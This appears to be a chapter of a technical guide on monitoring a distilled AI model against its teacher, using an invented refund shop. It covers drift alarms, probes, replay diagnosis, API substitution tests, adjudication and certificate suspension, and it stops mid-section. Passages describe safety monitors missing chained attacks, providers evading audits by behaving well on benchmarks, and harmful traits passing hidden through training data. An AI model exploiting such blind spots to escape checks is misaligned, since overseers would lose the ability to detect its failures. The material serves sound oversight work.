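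The mix of decisions is even simpler to track. Suppose the student normally approves 80% of requests, and a fault makes it approve 2,000 a day that it used to refuse. The approval share rises to 81%, and that one-point increase is about eleven times the typical chance variation in a day's figure. But equal numbers of wrong approvals and wrong refusals leave the mix unchanged, so this check misses them, as does Richter and colleagues' test.

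A fall in the student's confidence can reveal unfamiliar wording in requests. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) give a method for estimating accuracy from confidence, which the shop uses to estimate agreement with the teacher. Agreement was 98% at certification, so the shop finds the confidence level that 98% of those decisions exceeded. If only 95% of later decisions exceed it, the estimated agreement is 95%. In the paper's tests, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method misses requests that the student gets wrong with high confidence.

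The shop could also run a lower-precision copy of the student and note where the two differ. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that this signal partly repeats the confidence score. Adding it to confidence gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model no clear gain on two standard question sets, but did help on a third. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained on one of the first two sets but not on the third. The shop would therefore have to test whether the extra copy helps with refunds.

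A probe is a small model trained on the student's activations, the numbers its network computes between input and output. It can detect some of the student's confident errors because the activations may contain information that the final decision did not use. A probe will miss a new kind of request if its activations resemble those of decisions the teacher previously confirmed. It also requires access to the network's internals, which may be unavailable if the student is rented from an outside provider.

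### An error estimator in place of labels

The best-developed probe method has a precursor that needs only the inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to streams without labels. Labels are the true answers, which for the shop are the teacher's decisions. A second model, trained on past labelled cases, predicts the size of the first model's error.

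These predictions can be poor, because the method only has to separate large errors from small ones. On labelled cases kept out of the training, it looks for a cut-off that flags as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, such as 20%. After release it tracks the share of cases flagged. In the shop's terms, the lower bound on disagreement since release is

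$$\hat L_t=\bar F_t-\hat P_0(\text{flagged, but the models agree})-w$$

where $\bar F_t$ is the share of decisions flagged so far, the middle term is the share of false flags in the labelled data from before release, and $w$ is a margin for chance. The alarm rule is the same as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a chosen limit if false flags are no more common after release than before. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in about half of their test cases. In the rest, the excess was often less than one percentage point, which they consider very small. An excess of about that size would be serious for the refund shop, because its 2% disagreement rate is only one point below its 3% limit.

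The experiments created harmful shifts by leaving most of some group out of the training data, such as cases above the median on one feature, and gradually bringing it back in the live stream. Across four datasets, the method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Feeding the estimated errors directly into the original test detected 67% of the shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. On United States census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, the method detected only 48%, and 2% of its alarms were false.

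Those results come from a sensitive variant that tracks only the errors the estimator flags. The variant described above, which tracks all large errors, gave fewer false alarms but missed many more shifts, including every shift in a house-price dataset.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate errors from a model's activations instead. Their fast models are safety classifiers, which label each exchange between a user and a chatbot as safe or unsafe so that an application can block the unsafe ones. The slower judge is GPT-5-Nano, which applies the operator's written policy. The classifiers were not distilled from this judge, but the problem is still to estimate when the fast verdict would differ from the slow one.

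For an exchange with activations $z$ and verdict $y$, the probe calculates

$$s_y(z)=\sigma(w_y^\top z+b_y)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_y$ and constant $b_y$ come from examples that the judge has labelled. The score $s_y(z)$ is the estimated probability that the judge would agree with the verdict.

"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate weights because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Violent language, for example, might make a "safe" verdict more doubtful and an "unsafe" one less so, which a single set of weights can't express. Separate probes gave better agreement with the judge than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons.

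The system reverses any verdict with a score below one half. This raised agreement with the judge in all six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets, in the largest case from 78.7% to 92.0%. The reversals caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifiers had let through. For Llama-Guard-3 on one dataset, they caught 70%, while a probe that used only the confidence score caught 22%. The missed exchanges tended to have confident "safe" verdicts.

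The corrections move the classifier towards the judge, even where the judge is worse. In one combination, correction reduced the classifier's agreement with human annotators from 98.7% of exchanges to 95.7%, although the classifier had an unusual advantage because it had trained on much of that dataset.

To detect drift, the monitor counts scores below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for each verdict. Each of the four counts feeds a running test much like CUSUM, which raises an alarm if low scores become persistently more common than in a clean initial stretch of 2,000 exchanges. Sandoval and Topcu set the alarm thresholds by replaying that stretch, allowing a 30% chance of a false alarm over the next 19,000 exchanges.

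They tested detection with Llama-Guard-3 on ten harm categories they had kept out of the probes' training, using ten random seeds for each. In each run, after the clean stretch, the share of exchanges from one category (the "attack") rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median attack share of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 exchanges had arrived since the attack began, roughly 420 of them from the attack.

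On 90 clean streams, the monitor gave 14 false alarms, or 15.6%, within the generous allowance. A simpler monitor, which only compared the distribution of confidence scores with an earlier one, also detected all 100 attacks, at a median share of 13.4%, and gave no false alarms. For detection alone, then, using the activations gave slightly earlier alarms but more false ones. The method of Garg and colleagues, adapted to run continuously, raised an alarm on all 90 clean streams because the share of low-confidence verdicts was slightly higher in the clean traffic (7.3%) than in its calibration data (6.1%).

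The drift in these tests was artificial, and Sandoval and Topcu warn that the monitor can miss changes in agreement that leave its event rates unchanged.

### What happens after the alarm

When an alarm goes off, the judge labels 300 new exchanges with the same share of attacks as the traffic had at that time. The system uses them to refit the probes and leaves the classifier unchanged. The judge then labels another 300 exchanges to test the new probes. They pass if the share of unsafe exchanges the system catches is at most 5 percentage points lower than before the attack, and the share of harmless exchanges it blocks is at most 5 points higher. If they fail, the judge labels another 300 for refitting, up to 1,200 in total. If the probes still fail after that, the engineers have to retrain the classifier.

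In a separate set of 100 episodes, again with ten categories and ten seeds, 79 ended in a successful repair within this budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, 87 succeeded.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the repairs worked. In 35 of the 79 successes, the new probes caught no more unsafe exchanges than the old ones on the same test, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The catch rate measured in a 300-exchange test also has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so a repair can pass or fail by chance. When Sandoval and Topcu re-examined one failed episode with a test of 2,820 exchanges, the original classifier with refitted probes passed.

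They also ran five chains of attacks, each with one category after another on the same deployment. After each successful repair, the monitor treated the attack as part of normal traffic. Three chains ended with a failed repair. The other two ended when a new attack raised no alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up 54% and 43% of the traffic the monitor treated as normal. Without an alarm, the judge labelled nothing, so nobody could tell whether the last attack had done any harm.

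### Disagreement among plausible models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for inputs on which the training data leave the answer open. Many slightly different models could have fitted the same data. On familiar inputs they mostly agree, and on unfamiliar ones they may not. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. During training, the last layer of the network learns a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single value. Each draw from that distribution acts as a plausible alternative model.
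2. Before release, the method takes many batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, it draws $K$ alternatives and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's ordinary predictions.
3. After release, it calculates the same maximum for a batch of $m$ live inputs:

$$\tilde\phi=\max_{k\le K}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\ne\bar y_i\}$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the model's ordinary prediction and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction of alternative $k$. D3M raises an alarm if $\tilde\phi$ is among the highest 10% of the values recorded before release, so about 10% of batches trigger a false alarm when nothing has changed. Checking one batch an hour would produce two or three false alarms a day.

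The table shows how often D3M detected shifts known to harm the model, by the number of live inputs in the batch.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Small photographs, newly collected set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides, different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results for heart disease varied widely between repeated runs, and the best competing method reached 98% with 50 inputs. In another test, on hospital records, D3M seldom raised an alarm over several years in which the model's performance hardly changed. It did raise alarms when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was given data from enough patients in other age groups to make its performance drop.

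Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, but these concern disagreement among plausible models, which may rise without any increase in errors. To link disagreement to errors, they assume that the correct answer to each input stays the same and that the distribution of inputs shifts by at most $\kappa$ in total variation. Their result then requires disagreement between the deployed model and an alternative to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error rate. That condition can't be met, because such a shift can raise the disagreement between two fixed models by at most $\kappa$. The support for D3M therefore comes from its experiments.

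The method can miss harmful shifts and raise false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the alternatives can differ from the model as much on old inputs as on new ones, the chance of detection falls to roughly the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. Amoukou and colleagues describe false alarms that occur when the inputs move to a region where the model is still right but the old data don't rule out alternatives that disagree with it. In their tests with batches of 2,000 or more, Detectron, an earlier method based on the same idea, detected at least 96% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own error estimator detected 40% to 74% of harmful shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false.

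If the refund shop assumes that correct answers stay the same, it assumes that the teacher never changes. The shop would also have to train its student with the special last layer, which would require a new certificate.

### Why these signals can't support a certificate

An error estimator learns from past audits, so it can fail on the same new requests as the student. Sandoval and Topcu prove that the average probe score equals the true agreement rate if the probe is calibrated to current traffic, meaning that verdicts scored 0.9 match the judge 90% of the time. Drift can break that condition, and they say the result holds "within calibration, not through drift".

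Suppose the shop's estimator flags 60% of disagreements and 3% of agreements at release. The shop can then estimate the disagreement rate from the share of decisions flagged, using the same formula it used to correct a judging model.

The table shows what happens if those two percentages change after release. All its figures are invented.

| Change | True disagreement | Decisions flagged | Estimated disagreement |
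|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| A new kind of request adds 3 points of disagreement, of which the estimator flags a tenth | 5% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| New wording raises false flags from 3% to 4% | 2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |

With a limit of 3%, the shop would keep the failing student and suspend the good one. More data wouldn't help, because with 200,000 decisions a day, chance plays almost no part in these errors.

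Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, determining accuracy from unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible predictor, so every estimator, however good, depends on assumptions about how the data have changed. Zhang and colleagues call such assumptions "difficult to validate". For example, if someone edits the teacher's instructions overnight, the requests, the student's decisions and its activations may all look the same as the day before. A monitor that uses only those will then give the same result whether the edit altered none of the teacher's decisions or most of them.

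### Warnings order audits, and audits decide

The signals are still useful for deciding when to run the teacher more often. A false warning then costs some teacher runs, and a missed one leaves the shop with the audits it would have made anyway. The refund shop's rule could read:

1. We monitor the requests, the mix of decisions, the student's confidence and a probe's scores on all traffic.
2. If any signal crosses its threshold, we audit 10% of decisions instead of 1% for the next three hours.
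3. We choose the extra audits at random from all traffic in the certificate's scope. Whenever audit probabilities differ, we weight the results accordingly.
4. Only the teacher's decisions count towards the 3% limit. No warning can suspend the certificate, and no quiet signal can extend it.
5. We keep auditing at least 1% of decisions when every signal is quiet.

Auditing at a 10% rate for three hours produces about 2,500 audits. The CUSUM test that compares 5% disagreement with 3% needs about 2,350, which would take 28 hours to collect at the ordinary rate. A prompt warning could therefore save the shop about a day.

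Each warning requires about 2,250 extra teacher runs. At the false-alarm rate that Sandoval and Topcu measured, the shop's traffic would produce about 1.6 false warnings a day, and the shop would have to run the teacher almost three times as often as now. A threshold that gives one false warning a week would add only about 320 runs a day.

The fifth point prevents the silent failure in the two chains of attacks. It also distinguishes this rule from MLDemon, which can postpone the next batch of labels when its detector raises no alarm. The ordinary audits show whether the estimator still works. In a week they find about 280 disagreements, enough to measure the share that the estimator flags to within about 6 percentage points. If that share has fallen from 60% to 40%, the shop should refit the estimator on recent audits and test it on audits held out from the fitting.

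## Finding out why agreement fell

When the alarm goes off, the hypothetical refund shop knows that the student and teacher disagree more often than before, but not why. The student, the teacher or the requests may have changed, and each change needs a different repair. To find out which changed, the shop can rerun both models on a fixed set of old requests and compare the results with the decisions it saved.

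### Replaying a fixed set

The shop sets aside 2,000 random requests from the 56,000 in its September certification sample. For each one it keeps the complete input, both decisions and the student's probabilities. It also keeps a working copy of the certified student and, if possible, of the teacher. After an alarm, it makes three runs.

| Run | Compare with | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
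| Today's student on the archived requests | The student's stored decisions | New weights, compression, instructions or serving software |
| Today's teacher on the archived requests | The teacher's stored decisions | A new teacher version, instructions or settings |
| The archived student and teacher on recent requests | The 2% disagreement at certification | A change in traffic |

Comparing decisions one by one is far more sensitive than comparing disagreement rates. An unchanged student that always takes its most probable option should reproduce all 2,000 stored decisions, apart from an occasional near-tie that rounding flips. Ten changed decisions therefore show that something about the student has changed, even though they can move the disagreement rate by at most half a percentage point. It takes more changed decisions to show that the teacher has changed, because its decisions vary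 between runs. Two runs of the shop's teacher differ on 2.2% of requests, so rerunning an unchanged teacher gives 44 differences on average, and between 31 and 57 about 95% of the time.

The replay has to give the model the same input it gets in use. Wang rebuilt each recorded shift-filling case with the software that prepares the live model's input, which made the text identical. The shop can locate a fault by storing the final text as well as the original records and running the student on both. If the student's decisions change only when today's software prepares the text from the records, the fault is in the instructions or the input format. If they also change on the stored text, the fault is in the weights, the compression or the serving software.

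If a student samples its outputs at random in live use, it must also do so in the replay. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models that cut a list short in roughly a fifth of samples, about as often as their teacher did. When the models wrote only their most probable output, nearly all the lists were complete.

### One case with numbers

Suppose the alarm sounds in November, when the student and teacher disagree on 104 of the latest 2,000 audits (5.2%). The shop reruns the student on the fixed set, and 1,999 of its 2,000 decisions match the stored ones. The exception is a near-tie, so the student hasn't changed. When the shop reruns the teacher, 108 decisions differ from the stored ones, well above the 57 that chance would explain.

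The provider still offers the September version of the teacher under a name that includes its date, so the shop runs it on the same 2,000 recent requests. The shop doesn't need to rerun the student because the student's decisions are in the log. The table shows how often each teacher version disagrees with the student.

| Teacher | September requests | Recent requests |
|---|---|---|
| September version | 40 (2.0%) | 44 (2.2%) |
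| Today's version | 100 (5.0%) | 104 (5.2%) |

Changing the teacher adds 60 disagreements on either set of requests. Changing the requests adds four, which is well within the variation expected by chance. The new teacher version therefore explains the rise in disagreements, and retraining the student on more recent traffic would have been wasted effort. The diagnosis takes 4,000 teacher runs, or about two and a half hours at full capacity.

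To find out what the new version does differently, the shop runs it several more times on the 108 requests where the decision changed. Most of the decisions that stay changed concern goods returned a day or two late, which the old version accepted and the new one refuses.

If the provider had withdrawn the old version, the shop could not have made the third run. It could still have reweighted the archive to match the current mix of requests, as in the example where a summer of cancelled concerts raised disagreement to 3.5%. Reweighting detects a change in the mix of familiar requests but not a new kind of request. The fixed set has the same limitation in the other two runs, because a fault that affects only new kinds of request doesn't change any archived decision. As with any retest, developers have to keep the fixed set out of the student's training data.

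### Is it still the same model?

A team that uses its teacher through an outside provider usually sees only the text the provider returns. The provider may release a new version, compress the weights to save memory, or quietly send some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares ways of detecting such substitutions. Tests on the returned text catch some kinds and miss others, while the model's token probabilities give stronger evidence if the provider reveals them. The paper also considers providers that evade detection by behaving well on known benchmarks, so the team should mix its archived requests in with ordinary traffic.

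*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for auditors who can run the genuine model themselves. They rank each answer from the API among many that the genuine model writes for the same prompt. If the API serves the genuine model, every rank is equally likely. Compressing, fine-tuning or replacing the model, or giving it hidden instructions, can make some ranks more likely than others.

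Honest providers can upset it too, because they choose their own settings for randomness and repetition and sometimes add instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. They run the returned text through the claimed model and calculate how surprising each answer is:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

$s_t$ is the negative log probability that the claimed model gives to the $t$-th token, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of $s_t$ if that model were writing. A large $z$ means that the answer contains tokens the claimed model would rarely write. The test then adjusts the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, until the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. This removes shifts that affect all the answers alike. The test raises an alarm if more answers still score above 3 than honest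 settings would produce, which for one of the models means more than 7 in 200.

On 26 interfaces that advertised ordinary service, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The researchers then simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught a substitute from another company at least 99% of the time. The previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. When one provider served it, the test caught it 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with long ones. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them answered by the older release.

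That weak spot matters for the shop because an update from one release to the next is the change it's most likely to face. The test also rarely flagged interfaces with weights compressed to four bits when the answers were short, partly because it was calibrated to accept some compression as honest. When an interface added its own instructions, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An audit costs at most 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing.

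After Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank test for honest variation, it detected none of the 10% substitutions on the same short answers. They tested their own version of a competitor's method, so the result needs an independent check. Both tests require the genuine model's weights, which the provider of a closed model keeps secret, but the shop can replay its fixed set without the weights.

### Fine-tuning and new situations

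Further fine-tuning can change behaviour that the training examples never mention, as Richter and colleagues found when fine-tuning on ordinary tasks made a model more toxic. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model only on number sequences, which a copy of the model had written under instructions to love wolves. Every training example began with a line telling the model that it was ChatGPT. With that line, 97.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, against a baseline of 8.9%. With Qwen's usual opening line, only 0.9% did, so a replay using that line would have missed the change.

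Unfamiliar situations can lower agreement without any change to either model. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, distilled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol into a nine-billion-parameter student that compares commands before a software agent runs one. The student and teacher preferred the same command 68% of the time in the first four turns of a task, but 54% in turns 17 to 32, after earlier commands had changed the state of the computer. Part of the drop may come from the teacher, as in other long episodes.

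Kang and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause. A third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labeled 1,810 of them clear mistakes by the student. About two thirds of these concerned what a command would do or whether it could run. Engineers can use such a list to decide where to add training examples. But Terra and Sol are both GPT-5.6 models, so they may misjudge the same commands.

### What people's verdicts add

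None of the three runs shows which model is right. People have to determine that by adjudication, judging a random sample of the disagreements and a smaller random sample of the agreements. The adjudicators should see the request and the refund policy, with the decisions in random order and no sign of which model made which. Sampling only the disagreements that look interesting would bias the result.

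Even before anyone judges a disagreement, the teacher's error rate limits the student's. Let $e_T$ and $e_S$ be their error rates and $d$ their disagreement rate. Let $a$ be the share of all requests on which only the student is right, and $b$ the share on which only the teacher is right. On every other request, both are right or both are wrong, so

$$e_S=e_T-a+b$$

Both $a$ and $b$ count disagreements, so together they can't exceed $d$. This gives

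$$e_T-d\;\le\; e_S\;\le\; e_T+d$$

If the student disagrees with the teacher on 2% of requests and the teacher errs on 5%, the student's error rate is between 3% and 7%. The rate is 3% if the student is right in every disagreement, and 7% if the teacher is.

Adjudication narrows this range and requires judging only the disagreements. Suppose the shop's staff judge 200 of the 1,120 disagreements from September and find the student right in 100, the teacher right in 80 and neither right in 20. The models disagree on 2% of requests, so $a$ is 1.0% and $b$ is 0.8%. The student's error rate is therefore 0.2 points lower than the teacher's, with a margin of about 0.3 points, so the two are about equally good.

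The shop does need to judge agreements to estimate either model's actual error rate. If 4 of 100 agreements are wrong, both models are wrong on 3.9% of all requests. Adding the disagreements that each model got wrong gives an error rate of 5.1% for the teacher and 4.9% for the student. But with only 100 agreements judged, the true share that are wrong could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The shop would need to judge about 400 to estimate that share within 2 percentage points. People make mistakes too, so two of them should independently judge some of the same cases.

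### A student that beats its teacher

The shift-filling student matched the teacher's recorded decision on 803 of 880 held-out cases. Wang had a professional scheduler judge all 77 disagreements and 115 of the agreements without knowing which model had made which decision. On the disagreements, the scheduler sided with the student 48 times and with the teacher 29 times. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

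When the results are weighted to represent all 880 cases, the student was right 88.8% of the time and the teacher 86.6%. The formula above gives the same result. The teacher's error rate was 13.4%. Subtracting the 5.5% of cases where only the student was right and adding the 3.3% where only the teacher was right gives a student error rate of 11.2%. From the disagreement rate alone, we could only have placed the student's error rate between about 5% and 22%.

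A student can beat its teacher, possibly because imitation averages out some of the teacher's lapses. Wang's teacher repeated its recorded decision on only 72.7% of reruns, and a student that learns the teacher's usual decision avoids some of the unusual ones. Wang also removed from the training data recorded rejections that lacked a valid reason, which may have helped.

However, the student erred more towards approval than the teacher did. It approved 27.3% of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the teacher, and rejected 2.4% of those whom the scheduler would have approved, compared with 9.8%. That is about 26 more wrong approvals and 48 fewer wrong rejections per 1,000 decisions. If a wrong approval is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the teacher is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. Under the refund desk's invented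 weights, 10 for a wrong approval and 5 for a wrong refusal, the teacher would be the better choice.

The evidence is also thin. Wang replayed recorded cases offline for one task and one teacher, and one scheduler judged the disagreements. The replay included only the 880 of 1,604 cases whose text fitted the student's input limit. Wang treated the cases as statistically independent, although many came from the same agency or batch. A second scheduler might have split the 77 disagreements differently, and changing ten verdicts would have put the teacher ahead.

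### Should such disagreements count?

Suppose the refund shop's disagreement rate rises to 4%, and people find the student right in half of a sample of disagreements. If the shop doesn't count that half, the rate falls to 2% and the student keeps its certificate. One argument for this is that suspending the student would hand its decisions to a teacher that is no better, so customers would gain nothing.

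Every disagreement should count towards the 3% limit, even if the student's choice turned out well. The certificate records how closely the student follows a teacher that the shop trusts. A student that disagrees with the teacher twice as often as it did in the test has become less predictable, and its next disagreements may turn out worse. Excusing disagreements also lets the shop keep a certificate after an alarm, when it has most reason to be lenient.

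If the verdicts show that the teacher is wrong about late returns, the shop should correct the teacher's instructions. It can also add a second limit to the next certificate, on the share of decisions that only the teacher gets right, with the sample size and judges fixed beforehand. In the example, that share is at most 2%, and a shop might reasonably accept 4% disagreement if such errors are limited to 2.5%. It shouldn't switch to these limits while a certificate is in force.

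### Errors that both models make

In the shop's adjudicated sample, the models agreed on a wrong decision for 3.9% of requests. An audit of agreement counts these as successes. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would make the same errors, and *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows this for a simple mathematical model of distillation.

In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) measured how many errors students inherit from their teachers. They distilled six teachers into five small students that recognise sprays of particles from top quarks, and compared each student with an identical one trained without a teacher. In all 30 teacher-student pairings, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false positives. When two teachers disagreed about a spray that did not come from a top quark,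 a student was more likely to misclassify it if its own teacher had.

Distillation was still worthwhile because it removed more errors than it added. One student trained without a teacher wrongly accepted 303 sprays that the strongest teacher correctly rejected. After distillation from that teacher, it accepted 100. These results come from one task with two possible answers.

The training method affects which errors a student inherits. In the list experiment, Li and colleagues planted an error that made the teachers end about a fifth of their lists one item early. The students wrote their own lists during training, with the teacher grading every token, and almost never made this error. Training that minimised the KL divergence from teacher to student raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points within 42 steps. Minimising the divergence in the other direction, from student to teacher,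 raised it by less than 0.05 points.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Let $q$ and $p$ be the probabilities that teacher and student end the list early, and $\eta$ the size of the training step. At each such decision, the logarithm of the student's odds moves by about

$$2\eta(q-p)\quad\text{or}\quad 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where the expression on the left applies to the teacher-to-student direction. If $q$ is 20% and $p$ is 0.07%, the left one gives $0.4\eta$ and the right one $0.008\eta$, because a student that hardly ever ends a list early gets almost no push to do so.

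The calculation predicts which method passes on the error but not how quickly. With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the error even with the slower method. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their samples acquired it within the original 42 steps. So a student that hasn't picked up an error after a short training run may still pick it up later.

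### Could another model find them?

Unrelated models often make the same mistakes, so the shop may miss errors if it asks one to check the agreements, although that is much easier than asking people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on a different leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

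Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A stronger checker may therefore share more of the teacher's errors than a weaker one. They also used some models to grade others. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so the graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

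Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select that model's answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies were also correlated, at 0.77 on average, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

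A second model can still help the shop choose which agreements between student and teacher people should judge. Errors are probably more common where the second model disagrees with both, so people can judge a larger share of those cases. They also have to judge some of the rest and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Hidden traits

A student can also take on traits of its teacher that nobody would notice in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies also passed to students this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The wolf experiment was a later test of this effect.

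An audit of refund decisions would probably miss such a trait. If the trait never affects refunds, the student's and teacher's decisions match as before. If it does, both models may err in the same direction, which the audit would count as agreement.

Cloud and colleagues first reported that the effect occurs only if teacher and student start from the same base model. A peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and according to the summary by Nature Asia (2026), the effect occurs "mainly" when the two models share a base. The traits were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree, and the researchers don't know how the numbers transmit them.

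Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It depended on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the opening instructions changed, as with the wolves.

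They therefore call the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA. That explanation may not apply to the OpenAI models in the original study, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them. If the refund shop can choose its student's base model, it can reduce the risk by picking a different one from the teacher's.

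## Suspending, revoking and restoring the certificate

Once the invented refund shop knows why agreement fell, it has to decide what the student may still do. Its certificate has five states, and each slice of the traffic can be in a different one. If the certificate could only be on or off for all traffic, the shop would have to either ignore a fault confined to Portuguese requests or take all 200,000 daily decisions away from the student, when the teacher can make only 40,000 a day.

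| State | What the student may do | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Decide alone, with 1% of decisions audited | A passed certification test |
| Heightened checking | Decide alone, with 10% audited | A warning signal, a bad batch of audits, a new teacher version, or too few recent audits |
| Suspended | Decide nothing in the slice while the shop looks for the cause | An alarm from the running drift test, one grave disagreement, or a passed expiry date |
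| Revoked | Decide nothing in the slice again without a new certificate | A confirmed rate above 3% that the shop can't trace to an outside fault |
| Restored | Decide alone under a new certificate, with extra audits for a week | A passed retest |

A suspension can end without a new certificate. If a broken order database caused the disagreements, the shop repairs the database, confirms with new audits that the rate has recovered, and lets the same student resume. After a revocation, the student must pass a new test before it can resume.

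A limit on the disagreement rate doesn't cover every change. A retrained student starts with no certificate, since the old one is for version 4.2. A new teacher version doesn't change the student, so heightened checking is enough at first. Within hours the shop has enough comparisons for the basic test and can then decide whether to certify the student against the new teacher. If the shop starts to offer partial refunds, the old certificate still covers full refunds, and the partial ones go to the teacher until the student passes a test on them.

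A single grave disagreement suspends the student only for approvals above $5,000. The teacher already re-checks all of these, so it can decide those requests itself without extra work. Stopping the whole desk after each grave disagreement would be too strict. The certificate permits up to 20 a day, and even a student at a tenth of that ceiling makes two, so the desk would stop every day.

Audits usually fall short because the teacher has broken down. The teacher is also the fallback, so suspending the student then would leave nothing to make the decisions. The shop can let the student continue for a day, hold all large payments, and audit the unaudited decisions from the log once the teacher is working again.

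### Above the limit, or no longer shown to be below it

Suppose the shop has 2,000 random audits. If 47 or fewer find a disagreement, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below 3%. If 74 or more do, it can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is above 3%. If the count is from 48 to 73, it can't conclude either.

A shop that stops the student whenever it can no longer show a rate below 3% will often stop a good one. At a true rate of 2%, the count reaches 48 on about 12% of days. Small monthly re-tests have the same problem. The basic test passes a student with a true rate of 2% nine times in ten, so that student has only a 28% chance of passing twelve in a row. The rule can't work on a slice with fewer than 99 audits, because even a perfect record would be too short to show a rate below 3%.

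Waiting for proof that the rate is above the limit has the opposite fault, and for grave errors the wait is too long. If the shop relied on its 1% sample to catch them and the true rate was 0.02%, twice the ceiling, the student would make 40 grave errors a day and the audit would find one every two or three days. In a month, the shop would have about a two-in-three chance of showing that the rate was above the ceiling. By then it would have paid out at least $6 million on 1,200 wrong approvals.

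The burden of proof should depend on how much damage errors do. The student should stop as soon as the evidence no longer shows that it is below its ceiling if errors are grave and hard to undo. If they are mild, it should continue until the evidence shows that it is above it, judged by the running tests described earlier instead of a daily count.

The range in between calls for more audits. Three hours at 10% give about 2,500, which is usually enough for a decision if the true rate is 2% or 5%. But a student with a true rate of 2.95% could stay in the middle range for weeks, so the shop also needs a deadline. The certificate lapses if the upper bound is still above 3% after a week of heightened checking, or 140,000 audits. To keep the certificate, the student needs a measured rate of about 2.92% or less.

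### Removing one term at a time

Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, work out a full cycle of certifying, removing and restoring for a related problem. Two AI agents exchange messages, and each may understand a word differently. If one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases, and the second takes the term more narrowly than the first, the pair will miss cases while both appear to follow the same policy. The protocol certifies words one by one:

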